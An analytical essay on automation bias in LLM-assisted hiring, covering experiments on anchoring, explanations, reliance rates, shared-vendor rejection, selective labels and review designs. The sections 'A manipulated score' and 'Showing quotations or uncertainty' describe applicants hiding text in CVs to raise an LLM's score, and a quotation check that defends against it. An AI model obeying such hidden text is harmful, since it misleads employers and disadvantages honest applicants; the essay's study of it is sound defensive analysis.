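Suppose a reviewer would have given an applicant 50, but sees a score of 80 and settles on 65. The reviewer has moved halfway towards the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.5. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and moving about half is generally reasonable if the advice is honest and independent. A reviewer who sees the score before the CV never forms an initial judgement, so they can't tell how far the score has moved them.

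Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The participants repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from an AI that was not an LLM. About half of the AI's detections were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. The participants' final estimates were roughly a weighted average of their own earlier estimates (weight 0.55) and the AI's (weight 0.44).

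The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. By that standard, experts switched from a correct judgement to the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 cases (7%), and from a wrong judgement to its correct one in 29. An aid can therefore improve the average estimate while causing more errors at a cut-off. The same could happen in hiring, where a few points near the cut-off determine who gets an interview.

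The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the anchoring, because the experts also looked at each image a second time. A better second look would move them towards an accurate AI estimate even if they ignored it. No group repeated the task without AI, so the experiment cannot separate anchoring from the effect of a second look.

The order of the information seems to matter as well. In an experiment reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants saw a number either before or after the background text they needed for an estimate. When the number came first, their estimates covered 51% of the distance from the number to the true value. When it came last, it still influenced their estimates somewhat, but they covered 68% of the distance. The paper states an effect size of 0.52 standard deviations, but these averages and their spread give almost 0.8, so the exact strength of the effect is uncertain.

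Neither experiment involved hiring, but software that shows the score before the CV, as Manatal and Talenteria do by default, should produce stronger anchoring than software that shows it afterwards. Anchoring could also explain why participants in the German experiment didn't fully correct Turkish applicants' scores. Another possible cause is that they believed the scores were partly justified.

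### Time pressure and volume

In Dell'Acqua's model, a heavier workload raises the cost of checking, because time spent on one CV leaves less for the others. With an 85% accurate tool, raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces the share of CVs the reviewer checks from 49% to 20%.

Experiments on time pressure give less consistent results. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts ten seconds per image for half of the images. The experts relied on the AI significantly more under the time limit, but they abandoned correct judgements equally often, in 19 of 280 cases both with and without it. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without, but the cases were so few and the errors so varied that chance could explain the difference. Rosbach and colleagues also cite one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance and another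 in which it had the opposite effect.

More time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The problem persisted among the students in Cecil and colleagues' study, who had no time limit. A person with plenty of time may have no reason to use it, or may read carefully and still defer to the tool.

The number of applications may matter more than the time each one takes to review. At the pace of Dell'Acqua's recruiters without AI, an average opening with 242 applications would take about 80 minutes. Users of the weaker tool spent an extra ten seconds on each application, which would add 40 minutes. That extra time fell from 12.5 seconds per application in the first half of the task to 7.8 in the second, after no more than 32 scored applications. Their accuracy didn't measurably decline, and they may have become quicker at the task. But the drop gives some reason to doubt that a reviewer would be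 as careful with the 200th CV as with the first.

An employer short of time may ask people to review only the cases where the model is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions of this kind, none of them about hiring. The model had answered 76 of them wrongly. Seeing its output raised people's accuracy by 17 points on the questions it had answered correctly, but produced no significant gain on the ones it had answered wrongly, where participants adopted its answer more than half the time. They weren't clearly less accurate there than people without help, who also found these questions hard. Even so, a reviewer who sees only the CVs the model is unsure about, each with a score attached, may add less than the employer expects.

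### Defending the decision

Reviewers have a reason to accept low scores even when they have doubts. If a reviewer overrules the Lyon driver's score of 41, interviews him and finds him unsuitable, the manager may ask why the reviewer ignored the software. If the reviewer accepts the score and the driver was the best applicant, nobody is likely to find out. This explanation is plausible, but none of the hiring experiments has tested it directly.

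Some evidence suggests that advice does spread responsibility. In an experiment on selfish and generous behaviour, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged how responsible an adviser was for someone else's decision. When the decision-maker followed generous advice, participants rated human advisers 37.5 for responsibility and AI advisers 35.0. They rated human advisers only about 16 when the decision-maker ignored their advice. Following advice therefore moved some responsibility to the adviser, whether human or AI. These results may not apply to hiring, because rejecting a job applicant is very different from being generous in an experiment.

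Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy looked for the same kind of protection in court. In two survey experiments with three representative American samples, they asked how people assign blame to judges who agree or disagree with an algorithm. They found no evidence that departing from the algorithm's advice brings extra blame. Judges and recruiters may still fear such blame, and the fear could influence them even if it is mistaken.

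Concern about appearances can also lead people to overrule an AI. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found that people with reason to care how they looked to others followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew that the AI was 85% accurate, but the answers they replaced its recommendations with were right only about a quarter of the time. A recruiter who wants to be seen using their own judgment might likewise overrule accurate scores.

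Whether reviewers keep checking scores probably depends on what the employer treats as a mistake. Employers have some grounds for discouraging overrides. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, cites a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who more often overrode the recommendations of a job test tended to hire people who did worse. According to the review, this does not mean that less human discretion is better everywhere, and the test was not an LLM. But if a company asks reviewers to explain overrides and never agreement, they will soon learn that agreeing with the score is safer.

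Telling reviewers that they are responsible does not seem to be enough to counter this. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which emphasising users' responsibility for the final hiring decision did not help. In early work on automation bias, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues similarly found that making pilots accountable for their performance in flight scenarios did not significantly change how they performed.

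### Summaries and explanations

An LLM can give reviewers a summary of the CV and reasons for the score along with the score itself. After reading four sentences about an applicant, a reviewer may feel that they have read the CV. An 80-word summary takes about 20 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, as long as recruiters without AI in Dell'Acqua's study spent on an entire application.

The most detailed experiment on how LLM explanations affect reliance comes from outside hiring. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional LLM called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both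 and some with neither. Without sources, explanations had these effects:

| | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Likely to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer | 65.3% | 27.6% |
| Rating of the justification for a correct answer (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 |
| Rating of the justification for a wrong answer (1–7) | 2.81 | 5.51 |

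Participants often agreed with wrong answers even without an explanation, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both wrong and correct answers, though more for correct ones. More worryingly, participants rated the reasons for wrong answers as highly as the reasons for correct ones, and they were much less interested in asking further questions after reading an explanation. If reviewers react the same way, a written justification will make them less likely to look for information that would disprove it.

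Without an explanation, links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. With both links and an explanation, agreement was 76.9%, so the explanation cancelled most of the benefit. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. After a wrong answer, participants were right 37% of the time when they opened a link and 24% when they didn't, although people who click may also be more careful in other ways.

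In hiring, the source is the original CV, which is often one click away from the summary. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that many reviewers won't open it, especially when the summary seems complete. Unlike paid survey participants, recruiters have a professional reason to look, but they also have far more documents to open.

Participants did notice some bad explanations. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes and then gave figures that put the share at about half. Agreement with the wrong answer was 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Most people still accepted the wrong answer even when the explanation contained evidence against it. An LLM summary that leaves out an applicant's lorry licence and then describes the applicant as unqualified doesn't contradict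 itself, so the reviewer doesn't get even that clue.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports more favourable results from a newer experiment, which used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its mistakes. When they also saw an LLM's explanation, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. The percentages imply that the AI alone was right about 60% of the time, which is better than people who saw only its answers but worse than people who also saw explanations.

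The difference may be how easily people can check the reasons. An LSAT question contains the material needed to answer it, so a reader can test each step of an argument against the text. Theta's questions depended on facts that participants mostly didn't know and would have had to look up. If so, explanations should help reviewers who have the CV open, and do more harm when reviewers read them instead of the CV. A specific reason, such as "no hazardous-goods certificate", should also help more than a general one, such as "strong leadership potential", because the reviewer can check it against the CV.

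Cecil and colleagues' results don't fit this neatly, since explanations didn't help their participants even with the CV at hand. But those explanations didn't come from today's LLMs, and their format may matter. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends testing this by comparing reviewers who work alone, reviewers who see only an AI prediction, and reviewers who see a prediction with reasons linked to evidence in the application.

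## How reliance multiplies one wrong score

A reviewer who usually accepts the LLM's score can make fewer mistakes than one who works alone, and still catch hardly any of the LLM's mistakes. A short calculation shows how, and gives a rough idea of what happens when an applicant manipulates the score or when several employers buy it from the same vendor. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured all of them for a single employer.

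### One employer

Suppose the LLM misjudges an applicant with probability *a*, either by recommending an unsuitable person or by rejecting a suitable one. A reviewer working alone is wrong with probability *e*. With the score on the screen, the reviewer copies it with probability *r*, the reliance rate, and otherwise judges the CV independently. The final decision is then wrong with this probability:

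total error = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*e*

If *a* is 0.10, *e* is 0.20 and *r* is 0.90, the total error is 0.09 + 0.02, or 11%. The same reviewer working alone would be wrong 20% of the time. But when the LLM is wrong, every copied verdict is a mistake, so the formula changes:

error when the LLM is wrong = *r* + (1 − *r*)*e*

This comes to 0.90 + 0.02, or 92%. For 1,000 applicants, the mistakes divide as follows:

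| | Applicants | Mistakes by the reviewer alone | Mistakes with the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM is right | 900 | 180 | 18 |
| LLM is wrong | 100 | 20 | 92 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 110 |

The LLM prevents 162 of the reviewer's mistakes in the large group and causes 72 in the small one. The employer gets 90 fewer mistakes overall, but 72 people get a wrong decision that the same reviewer would have got right without the LLM.

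Total error is a weighted average of the LLM's error rate, *a*, and the reviewer's own error rate, *e*, so relying on the LLM lowers it only if *a* is below *e*. If the LLM were wrong 30% of the time instead of 10%, total error would rise to 29%. Total error also can't be lower than both *a* and *e*. With the LLM wrong 10% of the time, adding human review makes the result slightly worse than using the LLM alone.

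Human review can beat the LLM only if the reviewer copies wrong verdicts less often than right ones, and the calculation assumes this doesn't happen. If a reviewer copied 90% of the right verdicts but only 50% of the wrong ones, the total error would fall to 7.8%.

The experiments on hiring all imply reliance rates below 90%. At 81%, the highest rate in the University of Washington experiment, the total error would be 11.9% and the error when the LLM is wrong would be 84.8%. At 18%, the rate among the HR employees whom Cecil and colleagues studied, the total error would be 18.2% and the error when the LLM is wrong would be 34.4%. But for a CV that the reviewer never opens, *r* is effectively 100%.

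The second formula also assumes that the reviewer finds cases that are difficult for the LLM no harder than the others. If fluent prose misleads both, the reviewer working alone would be wrong in more than 20% of these cases, and less of the damage would come from copying.

### A manipulated score

Now suppose the LLM would give an unsuitable applicant's CV a low score, but the applicant hides text in it that makes the score high with probability *s*. The reviewer can't see the text, so it has no effect on an independent judgement. The applicant passes with probability *sr* + (1 − *r*)*e*. If *s* is 0.6, that is 0.54 + 0.02, or 56%.

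An independent reviewer would pass this applicant 20% of the time. A reviewer who relies on an unmanipulated low score would do so only 2% of the time, so the LLM gives good protection against unsuitable applicants until one of them learns how to influence it. The value of 0.6 for *s* is an assumption. In Mu and colleagues' tests, manipulation promoted 42% of plainly unsuitable applicants, and using that figure instead would give this applicant a 40% chance of passing. Whatever the reliance rate, a manipulator has a better chance with a reviewer who relies on the LLM than with an independent one if *s* is greater than *e*.

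The employer would probably not notice this in its overall results. If one in 100 applicants were unsuitable and used such text, the total error would rise by only about half a percentage point.

### The same score at five employers

Suppose our lorry driver from Lyon, whose licence the LLM missed, applies to five haulage companies that all get their scores from the same vendor. The LLM wrongly gives a good applicant a low score with probability 0.10, and each company's reviewer then rejects the applicant with probability 0.92. All five reject a good applicant with probability 0.10 × 0.92⁵, or about 6.6%. Five independent reviewers without an LLM would all reject a good applicant with probability 0.20⁵, or about 0.03%, roughly 200 times less often.

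The damage comes from companies sharing one score, and using AI without sharing scores would reduce it. If the companies used five LLMs with unrelated errors, each would wrongly reject a good applicant 11% of the time, and all five would do so about 0.002% of the time. A good applicant would receive an average of 0.55 wrongful rejections from the five companies with either shared or separate LLMs, compared with one from reviewers alone, but sharing concentrates those rejections on the same people.

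The calculation assumes that the five companies want the same things, that the LLM gives the CV the same score each time, and that the reviewers' own mistakes are unrelated. All three make the gap look larger than it would be in practice. Scores vary between runs, as Privacy International found, which gives a misjudged applicant another chance. Human reviewers often share preferences, such as for well-known employers, so five of them would all reject a good applicant more often than 0.03% of the time.

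The result also depends heavily on the reliance rate, *r*. It falls from 6.6% to 4.4% if *r* is 81%, and to about 0.2% if *r* is 31%, the rate among the French recruiters who received wrong advice from an algorithm.

### Four million real applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 4.2 million real applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the applications went through one vendor, pymetrics, which assessed people on computer games instead of CVs. The games measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed.

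For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. It recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. It also stored each person's game results and reused them for any other application within 330 days.

Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10% received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. The pass rate was roughly half, so if the results were independent, these figures would be about 6% and 0.1%. The researchers calculated a baseline from each job's actual pass rate, and the observed share was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

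The 4% that Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* represents only about 20 of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten jobs. The 10% comes from nearly 36,000 people and is much more reliable. Most applicants (84%) applied for only one job through pymetrics.

Lichtenberg also writes that someone who applies to two companies that use pymetrics gets "the same score, twice", but this is true only if the companies share a model. The researchers found 42 shared models, but few people applied to two employers that used the same one. In most cases, different models produced similar outcomes from the same stored game results.

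Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run about 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 of them. But few people can apply for every kind of job. When the researchers limited applicants to jobs related to the ones they had chosen, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

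Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 artificial CVs to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. Rejections in that study were close to what independent decisions would produce. For example, 28.9% of artificial applicants with four applications heard from no employer, compared with an expected 33.3%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra rejections in their own data may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening.

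This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their CVs to be equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, so five good recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. The pymetrics data include no independent measure of applicants' quality, so we can't tell from them how many of the shared rejections were mistakes.

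The data also don't show what employers did with the recommendations. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the research team, says that the tools "shut the same people out of jobs everywhere they apply", but the data show only that pymetrics did not recommend these people. The team considers rejection very likely without a recommendation because an average position received 2,404 applications. However, it cites another study, with fewer applicants, in which people shortlisted 18% to 31% of those ranked in the bottom half.

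### Different vendors, similar mistakes

Buying scores from different vendors reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 LLMs from five companies rate 60 real CVs for 30 jobs. People rated a quarter of the 1,800 CV-job pairs, and the researchers treated the difference between an LLM's rating and the human one as the LLM's error. For two LLMs of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. More accurate LLMs had more similar errors.

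Some of this correlation may come from errors by the human raters. If a rater undervalued a CV, every LLM that scored it correctly would appear to make the same mistake of overrating it.

The team then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all of them used one LLM, they would all turn down the same 75%. When 20 employers each picked an LLM at random, about 20% of applicants still got no interview anywhere. If each employer had instead chosen applicants independently at random, only 0.3% would have been left out. Some of the 20% were probably unsuitable for the job, and the simulation didn't separate them from good applicants whom the LLMs had misjudged.

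A newer experiment separates agreement about qualifications from agreement about age, race and gender. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten open LLMs pairs of artificial profiles for 76 occupations and asked which applicant to interview. They tested each LLM before and after post-training, which turns a system that only continues text into one that follows instructions. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten LLMs chose the other applicant in more than half of the runs.

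Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. For comparison, ten separate coin tosses would produce nine or more losses about 1% of the time. Most of the increase seems to have a good cause, because the LLMs paid more attention to how well each applicant's skills and background matched the job, so they agreed more often.

But eight of the ten LLMs also became less favourable to older applicants. Exclusion averaged 20.1% for people over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35. The experiment probably understates how closely real scores agree, because its ten LLMs came from ten developers, whereas many employers share a vendor. It probably also overstates agreement in another respect, because an excluded applicant lost to the same rival each time but would in reality meet different competitors at each employer.

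### If the number of jobs stays the same

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan dispute the claim that a shared algorithm excludes more people. Raghavan helped start the debate with *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), in which he and Jon Kleinberg asked whether employers are better off sharing one accurate ranking or using their own less accurate ones.

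The objection is that if there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people end up without a job however employers choose. The same holds if two companies hire one person each from three applicants. With a shared ranking, the second company hires the runner-up, so a given applicant misses out only by coming last, which happens in two of the six possible rankings. With separate rankings, the applicant misses out in 12 of 36 combinations, so the risk is one in three either way.

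This is a fair criticism of the calculation for five employers, which fixes how often each employer makes a mistake but not how many people get hired. If all five reject the lorry driver, five other people may get the jobs. The 6.6% is therefore the risk that all five employers will reject one particular good applicant because of one mistake, and it doesn't measure unemployment.

Whether employers share a score still matters to the individual applicant. Someone who has had bad luck with four employers has a fresh chance with the fifth if each scores CVs separately, but if they share a score, the cause of the first rejection is still there. Hedden and Raghavan's argument also fits best where employers rank everyone and work down the list until they have filled the job. It fits less well where software rejects everyone below a fixed score, since an employer could then leave a job empty.

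Simulations by Kim, Garg and colleagues support parts of both positions. In them, 30 employers each hired one person from a pool of 60 applicants, so the number of jobs was fixed. When all employers used the same LLM, the people who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. But applying widely helped much less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

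That is fairer to people who can't spend their evenings filling in forms, but worse for a good applicant with an undeserved low score, who can do little to make up for it. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one shared algorithm than in many separate ones. This is plausible only if someone outside the vendor can test the algorithm. The pymetrics study was possible because the company voluntarily gave researchers its data.

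### Why the mistakes persist

An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, so its omission errors usually stay hidden. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, and the employer makes the wrong decision 11% of the time. It shortlists 267 suitable people and 77 unsuitable ones, and rejects 33 suitable people, about 28 of whom the LLM scored too low. Interviews can reveal the 77 unsuitable people but not the 33 suitable ones it rejected, so the employer sees only that 78% of its shortlist was suitable. If it had rejected 100 suitable people, three times as many, that share would only fall to 72%.

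Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) compares it to lending, where a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. The problem also limits research on hiring. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), the employer's records include demographic details for every applicant but hiring outcomes only for those who got an interview.

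Statistical methods can fill some of the gap by comparing rejected applicants with similar people who got the job. But Chen, Li and Mao (2023) point out in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that this is harder when past decisions depended on unrecorded information, such as a recruiter's impression from a phone call. The same problem makes it harder to prove that an algorithm beats human decision-makers, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026).

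The missing information can also affect the next version of the software. ManpowerGroup trained its embeddings on applicants who had progressed, and pymetrics trained its models on employers' current staff. If a system wrongly scores a group of good applicants low and reviewers follow the scores, few of those applicants will appear among the successes that the vendor uses for retraining, so the new training data will contain little evidence of the error.

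Missing outcomes don't always work against the people an employer overlooked, however. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyses a manager who is biased against African Americans and hires few of them. Those hired have to be exceptionally good, including in ways the records don't show, so an algorithm trained on employees' productivity will overestimate how productive other African American applicants would be and recommend more of them. An algorithm trained on the manager's hiring decisions instead would be more likely to copy the bias.

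Some employers check for candidates their software misses. According to IT Brew, the consultancy West Monroe spent six months comparing an AI tool's selections with its own manual ones before adopting the tool, and found that the AI had left out people its reviewers preferred. The vendor adjusted the software to match the reviewers' preferences. This kind of comparison reveals some omissions, but it relies on the reviewers' preferences being right.

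### Recruiters without AI

Employers would not necessarily choose better without the software. Kline and colleagues found that the American companies they studied contacted applicants with distinctively Black names an average of 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. The gap varied greatly between employers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, employers discriminated against Black applicants for 7% of the positions in that study.

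In the pymetrics data, the algorithms for 10.6% of positions recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, and the difference was statistically significant. This percentage and the earlier study's come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't establish that the algorithms discriminated more. Some companies in the earlier study probably used screening software too, so its results don't reflect human judgement alone.

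Human decisions are also inconsistent. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately assess about 1,000 recorded interviews with applicants for three technology jobs in the United States. The recruiters' scores changed with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer influenced their scores for later answers. They also gave most applicants similar scores, which made the scores less informative. The AI's scores were steadier and more spread out.

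A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI's scores generally predicted who had found work, and at what level, at least twice as well as either the recruiters' scores or measures based on CVs. The share of women on the AI's shortlists was also over ten percentage points higher, and the share of people from under-represented ethnic groups was over seven points higher.

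These results are about interviews, and the CV-based measures performed weakly, which is a reason not to expect the same results from a CV score. The measure of success may also be flawed. Avery and colleagues report that most of America's 100 largest companies use the tool, so it may predict careers partly because other employers act on its scores. If the tool wrongly gave people low scores, they would then find fewer jobs, and the scores would look accurate.

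The 20% error rate that the calculation assumes for reviewers seems too low. Without AI, the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment were wrong 28% of the time, and the HR employees in Cecil and colleagues' experiments were wrong 32% of the time. The 10% error rate assumed for the LLM may also be too low. If the reviewer is wrong 30% of the time, the LLM is wrong 25% of the time, and the reliance rate stays at 90%, relying on the LLM lowers each employer's total error from 30% to 25.5%. But it raises the chance that five employers all reject a good applicant from 0.2% with independent reviewers to about 17% with a shared score. On these numbers, each employer has a small reason to rely on the LLM, while the harm falls mostly on rejected applicants, whom none of the employers will see again.

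## What makes reviewers check more, and what does not

An employer that wants reviewers to catch more wrong scores can warn them about errors, hold them responsible for the decision, or change what the screen shows. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested one version of each. The 93 participants were mostly psychology students, and only ten had experience in human resources. Each participant filled two vacancies, for a head of marketing and the manager of a psychosocial facility, by choosing five of ten applicants within ten minutes.

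A dashboard showed a score for each applicant, and participants could click to see further details. For each vacancy, the researchers planted three errors. Two applicants scored too high despite not meeting an essential requirement. A third scored too low because the dashboard had not recognised the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the details of the applicant's background.

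Kupfer and colleagues gave a control group basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that they needed to check the assessment. A third group read that data protection law required them to verify it, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasons afterwards. Within each group, some participants saw a single percentage for each applicant and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The researchers measured checking by the time participants spent, the clicks they made and the pages they opened at each level of detail.

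The warning had some effect on checking. For the first vacancy, warned participants opened about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with eight in the control group. But only four of the 18 comparisons between these two groups were statistically significant, and three of those concerned transcripts of applicants' chats with a chatbot. The transcripts couldn't reveal the planted errors. The warned group spent less time than the control group on the overview of each applicant's background, though that difference could be due to chance.

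Warned participants also chose no better than the control group. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five suitable applicants for each job, while the control group picked 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. But the warned participants rated their own decisions higher, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7, so an employer that asked its reviewers whether the warning had worked would probably get too favourable an answer.

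Responsibility did not measurably affect checking or accuracy. Participants who saw three ratings instead of one percentage looked at the first screen for longer, but didn't open more details or make better choices. The abstract's recommendation to use less aggregated data to reduce automation bias and improve decisions therefore goes beyond these results.

Participants who opened more pages of detail chose better, with correlations of 0.49 for the first vacancy and 0.34 for the second. Checking may have improved their choices, or careful people may both check more and choose better. The task was easy, since every group got more than four out of five right. That left little room for improvement, and with about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

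### Warnings and training in other studies

Gaudeul and colleagues' warning to professionals about discrimination also made no visible difference. The evidence for unconscious-bias training is hardly stronger, since taking an implicit association test first had no clear effect on how people responded to recommendations.

Older research outside hiring is more encouraging about some kinds of training. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify. In process-control experiments, people relied less on a system after seeing it make errors during training. Working in a crew didn't help in the flight simulator, so having a second recruiter look at the same score may not add much.

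Stressing how much depends on the decision may not help either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), which did not involve hiring, people with more at stake deliberated longer. They also tended to follow wrong AI advice more often, though the difference was not significant.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies of medical diagnosis in which interrupting doctors as they made a decision, for example with a checklist, improved accuracy more than teaching them about thinking errors. Psychologists call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. Most of the designs below use the same idea.

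### One vacancy with 200 applicants

Suppose a haulage company has 200 applicants and 20 interview places. Hidden text has lifted an unsuitable applicant to fifth place, and a good driver is 150th because the LLM missed the abbreviation for the licence. The reviewer usually looks at the top 40. A reviewer who follows the ranking will interview the unsuitable applicant, which is a commission error, and overlook the good driver, which is an omission error.

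The times in the table assume that a reviewer needs two minutes to read a CV properly and half a minute to check quotations from it or write a one-line reason.

| Design | Error it mainly targets | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the CV before seeing the score | Commission | 80 minutes for the top 40 |
| Show quotations from the CV instead of a score | Commission | 20 minutes for the top 40 |
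| Show how uncertain the score is | Either kind, near the cut-off | Almost none, apart from any extra reading |
| Require a reason for agreeing and for overriding | Commission | 20 minutes for the top 40 |
| Plant known wrong scores | Measures attention; corrects no real score | 10 minutes for five invented CVs |
| Read a random sample of low-scored CVs blind | Omission | 40 minutes for 20 CVs |

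Reading all 200 CVs would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. An employer that did this for every vacancy would save no reading time by using the LLM.

### Judging the CV before seeing the score

The best evidence for this design comes from an experiment on nutrition. Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 American adults photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others saw it only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button to ask for it.

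When the AI was wrong, 64% of people who were shown its suggestion right away chose the ingredient it named, compared with 48% across the three slower designs. The share who found the right ingredient was 8% with the immediate suggestion and 27% with the slower designs. People without any AI still did much better on the same meals, with 49% finding the right ingredient.

But over all the meals, the slower designs made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 57% compared with 56%. These averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. People had become more willing to reject its suggestions, including good ones. The three slower designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to think deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance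 on wrong suggestions, which suggests that busy recruiters might look for ways around them.

The benefit may disappear if the software then shows reviewers an argument against their decision. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), which also concerned tasks other than hiring, participants decided first and then read an argument that the AI's choice was better than their own. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw the AI's advice from the start. An LLM can produce such an argument for any applicant in seconds, so an employer that has reviewers decide first should probably show them the score without one.

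Kupfer and colleagues cite a hiring experiment in which people who assessed the applicants before seeing a ranking were more satisfied with their decisions than people who saw the ranking first. The ranking was always right, so the experiment couldn't show whether assessing applicants first helps people catch errors.

Recording a reviewer's first judgement also makes reliance easier to measure, as *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) points out. An employer with both the first and the later judgement on file can count how often reviewers change their minds, and in which direction.

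In the haulage case, the reviewer sees the page without its hidden text and judges the fifth-placed applicant before seeing the score. At the 20% error rate assumed earlier, the applicant passes this first judgement one time in five. If the reviewer reverses 30% of rejections after seeing the high score, the applicant's chance of an interview rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 44%. That is less than half the 92% for a reviewer who copies the score nine times out of ten. Sending disagreements to someone who has not seen the score would lower the applicant's chance further.

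The list also has to be in random order, because a reviewer who knows that a CV ranked fifth out of 200 knows roughly what it scored. The driver ranked 150th gains nothing unless the reviewer reaches that CV.

### Showing quotations or uncertainty

The screen could replace the score with the line of the CV that is evidence for each requirement. Beside "heavy goods licence", the reviewer would see a quotation, or an empty space if the LLM had found no licence. None of the hiring experiments described here tested this design. The nearest equivalent was Kupfer and colleagues' three separate ratings, which did not improve choices.

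Evidence from other fields is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, although most participants never opened one. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that wrong AI suggestions misled people whether the suggestions came as a label, written reasoning or highlighted text. An accurate quotation from a CV can still draw attention away from a more important line, so the reviewer needs the whole CV beside it.

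Quotations could still help with the manipulated CV. If the hidden text claims a licence, the LLM may quote it, but a reviewer who looks for the quotation on the page will find only white space. If the hidden text is a command to rank the applicant highly, the CV contains no claim of a licence to quote. The LLM might invent a quotation, but ordinary software can check whether the exact words appear on the visible page. This check takes the reviewer no time and doesn't depend on the LLM quoting accurately or the reviewer paying attention.

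Showing uncertainty is easier, but experiments have had mixed results. Buçinca and colleagues told some participants how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure, and this worked no better than an explanation alone. *Engaging with AI* (2025), also outside hiring, reports that a confidence display helped people follow right advice and resist wrong advice, though they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study on house prices in which a confidence score helped people judge how far to trust the model.

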